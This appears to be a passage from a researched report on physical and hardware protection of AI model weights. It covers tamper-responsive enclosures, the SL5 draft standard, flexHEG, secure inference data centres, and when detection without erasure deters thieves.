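For SR-9, the draft says that accelerators handling the weights need "comprehensive tamper protection" because a chip can only compute with readable data, which makes its computing cores an attractive target. The protection must therefore cover every place where confidential data is in plaintext, not just the small circuit that holds the keys. On an H100, it would have to cover the cores and the memory beside them.

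The draft is much less demanding about what happens after a sensor detects an attack. It states that "response mechanisms may include zeroization of sensitive data", and leaves the choice to the operator's risk assessment. Erasure is therefore optional, and an operator could fit a sensor that only alerts the guards and still argue that it complies.

This flexibility is understandable because a false alarm could interrupt an expensive training run, operators can't yet buy an accelerator that meets all the draft's requirements, and the draft is at version 0.1. But the standard is meant to stop attackers with $1 billion, and two operators could both claim to follow SR-9 even if one relies on guards five minutes away.

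The operator has to decide what the device erases. Wiping the keys leaves plaintext weights in the accelerator's memory, so that memory needs clearing too. This can be much faster than overwriting a drive. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which it can access at about 3,000 GB a second, so overwriting all of it would take about

80 GB ÷ 3,000 GB/s = 0.027 seconds.

A 2 TB model needs at least 25 such chips, which can all clear their shares at the same time. This estimate assumes the chips still have power and work normally after the attacker has broken in. A careful attacker would try to damage them first, so a designer would also need a way to clear the memory without relying on the main processor.

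SR-9 also sets no limit on how long detection or erasure may take, so a buyer who wants erasure within a tenth of a second has to write that into the contract. The draft is more specific about devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. They must have a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 3 or above, and each connection needs two such devices from different suppliers. The draft specifies no equivalent test for an accelerator's tamper protection.

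The draft also leaves testing largely to the operator. Contracts with chipmakers must list tamper protection as a requirement, and operators must check a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The draft gives memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned code as examples of what to check. An operator could run all three tests without physically attacking a chip. Johnston's team defeated seals that people trusted, so operators should also send a sample to specialists who try to break in.

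Chipmakers must also use anti-tamper measures during design and manufacture, because someone who alters a chip in the factory could install a back door that bypasses every other protection. Operators must repeat their inspections of critical hardware after its first use, at an interval the draft does not specify. NIST's catalogue suggests inspecting hardware after events such as a change in packaging or an employee's return from a high-risk country.

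For custody, the draft relies mainly on two-person control, encrypted media for large transfers and tamper-evident logs of attestation checks. The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The question is fair because the same company pays for every fault its officer finds.

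### Heat, fast links and repairs

The most detailed discussion of enclosing an accelerator is in Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the system for proving how developers use their chips. An enclosure for flexHEG poses most of the same engineering problems as one that protects weights.

Heat is the first of these problems. If the enclosure's wall sits between the chip and the plate that cools it, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the chip and plate are both inside, the heat still has to get out of the enclosure. An air-cooled enclosure probably needs holes, through which an attacker could insert a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path, and using radio waves to detect any change in the foam's shape.

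Some newer racks, such as Nvidia's NVL72, pack chips so closely that they need liquid cooling. The coolant pipes could pass through the enclosure's wall, with a similar barrier inside them. Alternatively, liquid could circulate within the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. That avoids a hole for the coolant but adds a heat exchanger, and probably a pump that staff can't reach without opening the enclosure.

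The accelerators also have to exchange data very quickly, because a large model runs on many of them at once. Any data that crosses an enclosure's wall needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power this would take if the chip did the work itself. They assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and a chip that performs 1.98 million billion operations a second. For the links between accelerators, which carry 900 GB a second, the answer is

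900,000,000,000 × 75 ÷ 1,980,000,000,000,000 = 3.4%.

The same calculation gives about 11% for traffic between the chip and its memory, and 0.5% for the slower connection to the rest of the server. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could do better. They suggest keeping a chip and its memory inside the same wall, as the H100's package already does.

Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that is permanently sealed, although repairs are easier if staff can open it. If, for example, each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 19% in a tray of four and 98% in a rack of 72. If the rack stayed sealed for four years, about 13 of its accelerators would fail.

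One solution is to install more accelerators than the customer needs and stop using the ones that fail, as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory. This is simpler in a rack like the NVL72, where the chips communicate through central switches. In a grid like the one Google uses for its own AI chips, data passes from chip to chip, so a single failure disrupts the routes.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many accelerators share an enclosure. If each enclosure has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, enclosing 100,000 accelerators separately would produce about 100 false alarms a year. Enclosing them in racks of 72 would require about 1,400 enclosures and produce one or two false alarms a year, but each would stop 72 accelerators, so the expected number stopped per year would still be about 100.

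A training run that uses the whole building would be interrupted far less often if tamper protection covered whole racks rather than single chips. That advantage shrinks if a rack has more false alarms than a single chip, which seems likely because a rack contains more moving parts and changes temperature less evenly.

An enclosure also has to be affordable. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider an extra 1% to 2% of the data centre's cost acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if senior leaders strongly support it. For a $550,000 server, those shares are $5,500–$11,000, $27,500 and $110,000 respectively.

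### Chip, tray, rack or building?

The enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole data centre. The table applies Petrie and Aarne's comparison to model weights.

| Boundary | Cooling | What needs encryption | Repairs | What one break-in could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Heat passes through a very thin wall | Everything that leaves the chip's package | Staff replace the package | One chip's share of the weights, and its keys |
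| Tray | Air or liquid crosses the wall | Traffic between trays | One failure may take several chips out of use | Several chips' shares |
| Rack | Liquid crosses the wall, or a heat exchanger does the work | Traffic between racks | Failures are likely every year, so the rack needs spares | Possibly the whole model |
| Building | Ordinary data centre cooling | Traffic between buildings | Staff repair machines in place | Whatever an intruder or insider can reach |

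Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design and introduce because they don't have to fit one particular chip. A rack-sized enclosure could follow standard dimensions and hold several generations of hardware. But its larger surface gives attackers more places to look for a flaw, and an attacker who gets through has access to many accelerators.

A chip-sized enclosure forces the attacker to use rarer tools, such as a focused ion beam. The chipmaker can also add it early enough to protect the chip on its way to the data centre. Each H100 holds only 80 GB, so an attacker who wants 200 GB of weights would have to open at least three.

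However, a single compromised chip may expose more than its own share of the weights. To save time, Petrie and Aarne propose that each device encrypt its outgoing data with one key and share that key with every recipient. They acknowledge that someone who compromises a receiving device could use its keys to read those transmissions. If the transmissions include weights, the thief could collect the rest of the model by recording network traffic. Separate keys for each pair of devices would limit the damage but require the hardware to do more work.

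Equipment is easiest to cool and repair when the protective boundary is the whole building, but staff are then inside that boundary. The SL5 draft therefore combines a hardened area with shielded racks and tamper protection on each accelerator. It leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Petrie and Aarne had little test evidence for any of these enclosures in April 2025. The flexHEG prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use to help check what it is computing, rather than to keep intruders out. The closest thing to a test of a larger enclosure was Staat and colleagues' trial of radio sensing in a single server, which gives little idea of how the method would perform in a liquid-cooled rack.

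Tamper protection has a longer track record in smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. The manufacturers publish so little about the protection that outsiders can't tell how much of it would work for an accelerator.

### A secure building or a secure module

Two proposals go further than adding protection to an ordinary data centre. One is a building used only to run finished models, and the other is a device that stores the weights and runs the model inside a single protected boundary.

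RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre design that aims for SL5. The design divides the computer systems into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. Each component has as few features as possible, which makes the proofs easier and leaves less for an attacker to exploit.

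These measures mainly address attacks through software and networks. A diode on the incoming connection stops anyone from sending weights out through that connection. The model's answers still have to leave, so the outgoing connection needs a limit on what or how much can pass, like the cap in the SL5 draft. A proof that a circuit follows its specification doesn't cover someone who cuts into the circuit, so the design also restricts physical access.

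RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make the building unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In 2024, by contrast, RAND assumed that leading models would have to be widely available online, which limits how far an owner can isolate them. The difference may matter less if, as the SL5 draft expects, companies increasingly use their most valuable models for their own research, where fewer people need a connection.

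The secure weight module is a less developed idea. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Developing the module ranked eighth in importance, while confidential computing ranked fourth. None of the six priorities they judged most cost-effective was a new hardware device.

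The module has "tamper-proof" in its name, but the paper describes it as "tamper-resistant". Neither term indicates whether the module erases anything when attacked, so a buyer or funder would still have to specify that.

The module would work like an HSM that checks a bank customer's PIN. A user would send a question and receive an answer, and the readable weights would never leave the module. Unlike the secure building, a module could in principle protect weights from everyone around it, including the data centre's own staff, so an owner could place it on another company's premises.

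The module's size depends on the model. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 H100s, so its module would be closer in size to a rack than to a plug-in card. Reducing the same model to four bits per weight would shrink it to 500 GB, which would fit in seven H100s. Even a dozen chips at 1,200 watts each would produce 14.4 kilowatts of heat, about as much as seven electric room heaters. The module would therefore have all the problems of a large sealed enclosure.

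After a false alarm, the owner could reload the model from an encrypted copy in minutes. Finding out whether the alarm was real, before trusting the module with the weights again, would take longer.

The secure data centre is closer to being ready than the module. RAND says that operators can build the data centre today with proven technologies, but it also recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. "Proven" therefore describes the parts, such as data diodes, hardened rooms and network encryptors, rather than the complete design. The module needs a tamper-responsive enclosure for a group of powerful accelerators, which does not yet have a comparable record. An owner could start with the data centre and add modules later to protect the weights from the data centre's staff as well.

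The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, because the same people worked on several of them. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's 2024 report and the paper by Gekker and colleagues. Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo, who also co-wrote that paper, contributed to the SL5 draft. Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, a security company that tests and audits AI developers, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could profit Irregular. Independent reviewers checked the paper for this conflict of interest.

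### What AI developers disclose

Some public information about how developers protect weights comes from design papers. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published one on confidential inference, which means running a model inside a TEE. The paper covers both the user's data and the model, and describes what a provider would have to guarantee, such as isolated memory and attestation. It sets out design principles and does not report what protects Anthropic's weights in its data centres.

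Irregular writes in its announcement of the paper that inference inside a TEE works on unencrypted weights while remaining "completely invisible to the outside world". The memory-bus studies show that this claim is too strong when an attacker has physical access to some widely used processors. Irregular is more cautious about protecting weights, calling confidential computing a promising part of a larger security system.

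Developers' security staff also helped with the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, but note that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document. It is also not evidence that any company has adopted the controls.

The clearest public estimate of where companies stand is an informal one that Thiergart (2025) gave in *Security*, a talk from May of that year. She put most leading developers at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3. She thought that a few might have begun some SL4 work and that others were much further behind. She based this on her own contact with the companies and said that none of it was publicly stated. The estimate is more than a year old, and the companies may have improved since.

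Thiergart also said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A company where this happens would gain more from removing those copies than from a better enclosure for its accelerators, because a thief could take a laptop instead.

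## When is detection without a response enough?

An operator that follows the SL5 draft could fit its accelerators with sensors that alert the guards but do not erase anything. Whether that is enough depends on what the attacker wants, how many devices they have to open, and whether they mind getting caught.

### Attackers who hide and attackers who don't

A covert attacker does not attack if he thinks he will probably be detected. Aumann and Lindell formalized this idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* for people who want to compute something together without trusting each other. They had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats who would cheat if they could get away with it but could not risk the embarrassment of being exposed.

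Aumann and Lindell use a measure called the deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In one version of their method, one party prepares ten scrambled copies of a calculation and the other opens nine of them at random to check. Someone who rigs a single copy escapes only if that copy is left unopened, so the deterrence factor is 9/10. Aumann and Lindell state that this does not prevent cheating. A cheater may still learn the other party's secrets, and the honest party has only a good chance of finding out.

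An overt attacker accepts being noticed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that need a licence to run. Its most ambitious case is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. The hijackers who apparently rammed security escorts on the way to Southern California also acted openly.

A thief can also stop needing secrecy after the theft. A technician who copies weights to a drive needs secrecy for the hour or so that the copying takes. Once he has delivered the copy and left the country, the discovery of a torn seal may not harm him. The seal deters him only if discovery at that point would still harm him.

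### Why evidence is enough for checking many chips

The strongest case for detection alone comes from flexHEG, a proposed system for proving how developers have used their chips. Petrie and Aarne rely on tamper evidence to verify past use because hiding a large training run would mean tampering with many chips. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 graphics processors, and DeepSeek used 2,048 for V3. A developer might explain a few missing chips as lost, but not thousands, and every employee who helps could report the scheme.

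Such a developer also has good reason to stay covert. Petrie and Aarne treat even states as covert attackers here, because a state that openly broke an agreement would have no use for false proof that it was complying. Even late discovery can be useful, since the other parties can retaliate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report by Aarne and Petrie (2025), assumes that retaliation will deter any attack that inspectors can detect. It proposes a register of chips so that inspectors know where to find the ones they pick at random. The chips could also log when they were switched off, and their owner would have to explain the gaps.

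This argument does not extend to promises about future use, which a state could openly break. For those, Petrie and Aarne want a device that disables itself. Both reports also acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

Aarne and Petrie also point out that an agreement that relies on verification becomes unstable if one side could do decisive harm before the others have time to respond. They think this would require an extremely fast attack, perhaps within hours, and do not find it particularly plausible at present. For someone guarding weights, though, the decisive harm is the copying, which can be finished in about an hour.

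### Ten thousand sealed units

Suppose an owner has 10,000 sealed units, inspectors examine a random 5% of them, and they recognise half of the opened seals they examine. These figures are only an illustration. The chance that any one opened unit gives the attacker away is

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

If he opens n units, the chance that inspectors catch at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.025)ⁿ.

This formula assumes that whether inspectors pick or recognise one opened unit does not affect their chances with the next. Random selection comes close enough to this, but recognition may not, because a thief is likely to use the same technique on every seal. If "half" means that half of all techniques fool the inspectors every time, opening more units adds much less to the thief's risk of being caught.

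| Units opened | Detection if each seal is an independent test | Detection if a technique always works or always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% |
| 2,048 | Over 99.99% | 50% |

For a hidden training run on 2,048 chips, independent checks make discovery almost certain. But if the attacker has a technique that the inspectors cannot recognise, he has an even chance of escaping however many units he opens. An owner cannot dismiss this possibility, because for about 15% of the attacks they graded, Johnston and Garcia knew of no method of detection. Aarne and Petrie use the same kind of formula for tests at the factory. Testing one chip in a thousand would give a 63% chance of sampling at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but the chance of catching the batch is that high only if the tests recognise every compromised chip they examine.

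The top row matters most to an owner whose units each hold a complete model. A thief needs only one of them and has a 97.5% chance of escaping the 5% inspection. Inspecting all 10,000 units would take 20 times as much work and still miss the thief half the time. If the damage stays visible and inspectors judge it independently each time, repeating the 5% inspection every month would raise the chance of detection to 26% over a year, but the thief might have had the weights for months by then.

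Splitting the model among many units forces the thief to open more of them, but perhaps not many more. Three H100s could hold enough of a 2 TB model to matter, and a thief who opens three units has only a 7% risk of discovery.

### Five situations

This section applies Petrie and Aarne's reasoning to five situations that an owner of weights might face. The answers are inferences from how each kind of protection works, and no standard prescribes them.

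| Situation | What the owner needs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights, and a check finds the change | Detection, and a refusal to load the file | Before loading |
| A thief has the ciphertext, but the key is safe | An organisational response | Before the thief gets the key |
| A thief secretly copies plaintext | An automatic response if he has to break in; strict control of access if he doesn't | Before he has copied enough |
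| An attacker openly seizes a machine holding plaintext | An automatic response | Before he can read the memory |
| An insider is afraid of discovery | Detection alone, for as long as he is afraid | Before he decides to act |

Detection is almost enough when weights have been altered. A program or an engineer still has to reject the file, but it does no harm until someone loads it, so there is no need to erase anything or act quickly.

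Detection is enough when a thief steals encrypted weights without the key, because people have time to withhold or replace the key. Even an unnoticed theft does no harm while the key stays safe, but an owner who notices it can make the stolen copy permanently useless instead of hoping the key never leaks.

If a thief opens a running server to secretly copy plaintext weights, the owner won't learn of it from a seal until the next inspection. Petrie and Aarne say that a device meant to prevent data theft should delete all its data and keys as soon as it detects tampering, then make the tampering known so that nobody trusts the device again. They suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and that staff investigate any that falls silent. This works even if the attacker destroys the transmitter, but the signal alone only speeds up detection.

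Automatic erasure doesn't stop an administrator from copying the weights with ordinary commands, because this involves no tampering. The owner has to restrict the administrator's access instead, for example with two-person control or a copy-resistant interface.

**Open seizure.** If soldiers seize a data centre in another country, its owner learns of it at once, so a seal adds nothing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that export rules could require tamper-responsive hardware as a precaution against this. Staff could in theory erase the machines themselves, but measures that rely on people to act in time have often failed. *Tamper Resistance - a Cautionary Note*, a 1996 paper by Anderson and Markus Kuhn, describes naval code books weighted to sink and cipher settings printed in water-soluble ink. Both depended on an alert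 operator, and enemies often captured the material in surprise attacks.

According to the same paper, the designers of American nuclear weapons planned for an even more determined opponent, a hostile government that might sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its own technicians, to get one that worked. The weapons therefore contain mechanisms that ruin them if a thief tries to use them, and destroying the arming code always has priority. When tests on a related control device showed that chip fragments 1 mm across survived its self-destruction, engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts more than 1 mm apart. A model's owner also faces an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

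Detection alone can be enough when an employee decides not to steal the weights because he expects to be caught, since there is then no theft to respond to. This is the only one of the five situations in which detection alone can keep plaintext weights confidential, and it depends on the employee's judgement.

### How far can deterrence go?

Aumann and Lindell expect a covert attacker to weigh the risk of discovery against the benefit of cheating. The comparison is unusually bad for the owner of model weights, because a thief who is caught later may still have the copy, or the money he sold it for. Suppose the weights are worth B to him and getting caught would cost him C. If he cares only about the average outcome, he is deterred when

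C × chance of discovery > B.

C has to be about 1.1 times B if the chance of discovery is 92%, and 40 times B if it is 2.5%. At the lower chance, an employee whom a buyer offers $1 million would have to regard the punishment as equivalent to losing $40 million to be deterred. Long prison sentences may seem that bad to some people, but an owner can't rely on everyone thinking so.

Detection works better in the arms-control setting because it also reduces what the cheat can gain. Aarne and Petrie model two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. If one secretly resumes the race and the other notices, the other resumes too, which keeps the cheat's head start small. In their calculations, even a 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race could keep both states in the agreement. This assumes that the first to cheat would have at most a 75% chance of winning, and that both states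 value victory only moderately more than the existing balance of power. A model's owner cannot reduce the thief's gain this way, because the stolen weights work just as well after the theft is discovered.

The owner also has to find out who tampered with the weights. A torn seal shows that someone opened the case, but several people may have had access to it. *Calling Out Cheaters* deals with a similar weakness in Aumann and Lindell's model, where an honest party can detect cheating but cannot prove it to a judge. Its method gives the honest party a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent person. The paper argues that people fear public humiliation or legal consequences far more than private discovery, so even a small chance of detection would be enough to deter them. The closest physical equivalents are signed custody records and camera footage that the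 suspect could not have altered.

These papers are mathematical, and their claims about how people respond to risk are assumptions. Real cases are less reassuring. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify vehicles to falsely pass official tests. The risk of exposure did not stop them, even though the company had a great deal to lose. John Walker's spy ring lasted about 18 years. We can learn little from such cases about how many people were deterred, because nobody hears about thefts that never happened. This also means that an owner cannot tell whether deterrence is working or nobody has tried yet.

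Some attackers have little to fear from discovery. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorist organisations that are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it. Deterrence is most useful against employees who can be prosecuted and want to keep their jobs. For readable weights, it is a sensible addition to controls on who can copy them, but a poor substitute for those controls.

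### Could erasure be abused?

A saboteur could exploit a device's ability to destroy its own secrets. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing protective hardware might plant a back door, then use a signal or a timer to disable other countries' accelerators. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper-detection and response circuits entirely separate from the processor that receives updates, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. An intruder with a drill could still set them off, but someone with that kind of physical access could disable the machine anyway by smashing it.

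The damage a saboteur can do by triggering a response depends on what the response destroys. FlexHEG has to stop anyone from using a chip after removing its controls, so Petrie and Aarne consider ways to ruin it permanently, including a voltage surge, thousands of tiny fuses, and nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy parts of the chip. An owner who only wants to keep weights secret can stop at erasing the keys and the readable weights, because ruining the chip as well adds nothing to their confidentiality. Staff can reload the model after a false alarm, so erasure is much easier to justify for protecting weights than permanent disablement is for enforcing a treaty.

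### Could erasure fail?

The 1996 paper describes a response that an attacker could cheaply disable. Early pay-TV smartcards arrived with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster sent signals to turn off the ones a subscriber hadn't paid for. To change its memory, the card needed a higher voltage supplied through a separate metal contact. Subscribers covered that contact with tape and could keep every channel even after cancelling their subscriptions. A tamper-responsive device has the same weakness if it needs power or permission from equipment the attacker controls.

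False alarms can also lead designers to abandon a response. One family of smartcards had a circuit to detect an unusually slow clock, which attackers use to step through a program one instruction at a time. But the clock often fluctuated when the card was switched on, causing so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the circuit. Buyers should check that the protections listed on a data sheet are enabled.

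States are harder to stop, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. After reading a draft of the 1996 paper, a senior official at a government agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that a defender can at most make the attack slower and more expensive. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists both anti-tamper hardware and the prevention of model theft as unsolved problems. A state can also buy the same device and practise on it. A Cambridge team worked out the design of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and such work usually needed about six samples of a chip.

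This is a good argument against relying on an enclosure alone, but not for using seals instead. An attacker who can get past the sensors of an erasing device can probably reseal an ordinary case too. It matters more whether the attacker can work on the device undisturbed, which Anderson and Kuhn call the critical question. Banks accepted security modules that a maintenance engineer could have defeated over two visits, because they kept the modules under observation and controlled the visits. If a hostile state controls the building and the guards, the owner would do better never to release the key there.

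### What late detection still allows

Anderson and Kuhn advise engineers to design systems that can survive the loss of some secrets. For example, an electronic payment system should keep working after thieves extract the keys from a few shop terminals, and should be able to detect intrusions, block stolen cards and recover. The owner of a stolen model cannot make it secret again, but can still limit the consequences of the theft.

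After detecting a theft, the developer first has to find the thief's route, which may be a technician, a flaw in the software that runs the model, or an infiltrated courier company. Suppose the developer finishes a new model every four months and the thief can copy each one. If nobody notices for two years, the thief gets six models. If the developer finds and closes the route after three months, the thief may get only one. Early detection doesn't undo the first theft, but protecting the later models could be worth more than the seal, camera or log that made the detection possible.

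The thief may also have taken things he can't use yet. If he collected encrypted copies of other models, the owner can still replace their keys. If he extracted a processor's attestation key, the chipmaker can revoke it before he uses it to request another model. Both steps work long after the break-in if the thief hasn't acted first.

Finally, the owner can warn others. Companies with the same servers may have the same weakness, and governments may want to prepare for whatever the stolen model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the owner can use its own copy to look for them and tell the software's maintainers. Aarne and Petrie argue more generally that those with the most computing power will keep a lead in capability and can use it to build better defences. A warning gives them more time to build those defences.

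An owner can do more when the evidence is precise. If a seal is torn and inspectors last saw it intact months ago, the owner may have to investigate everyone who has visited since. A sensor that recorded the time of opening may narrow the search to a single shift. Changing keys, reviewing logs and closing a suspected route cost very little compared with training a model, so an owner can do all three without waiting for proof that anyone copied the weights.
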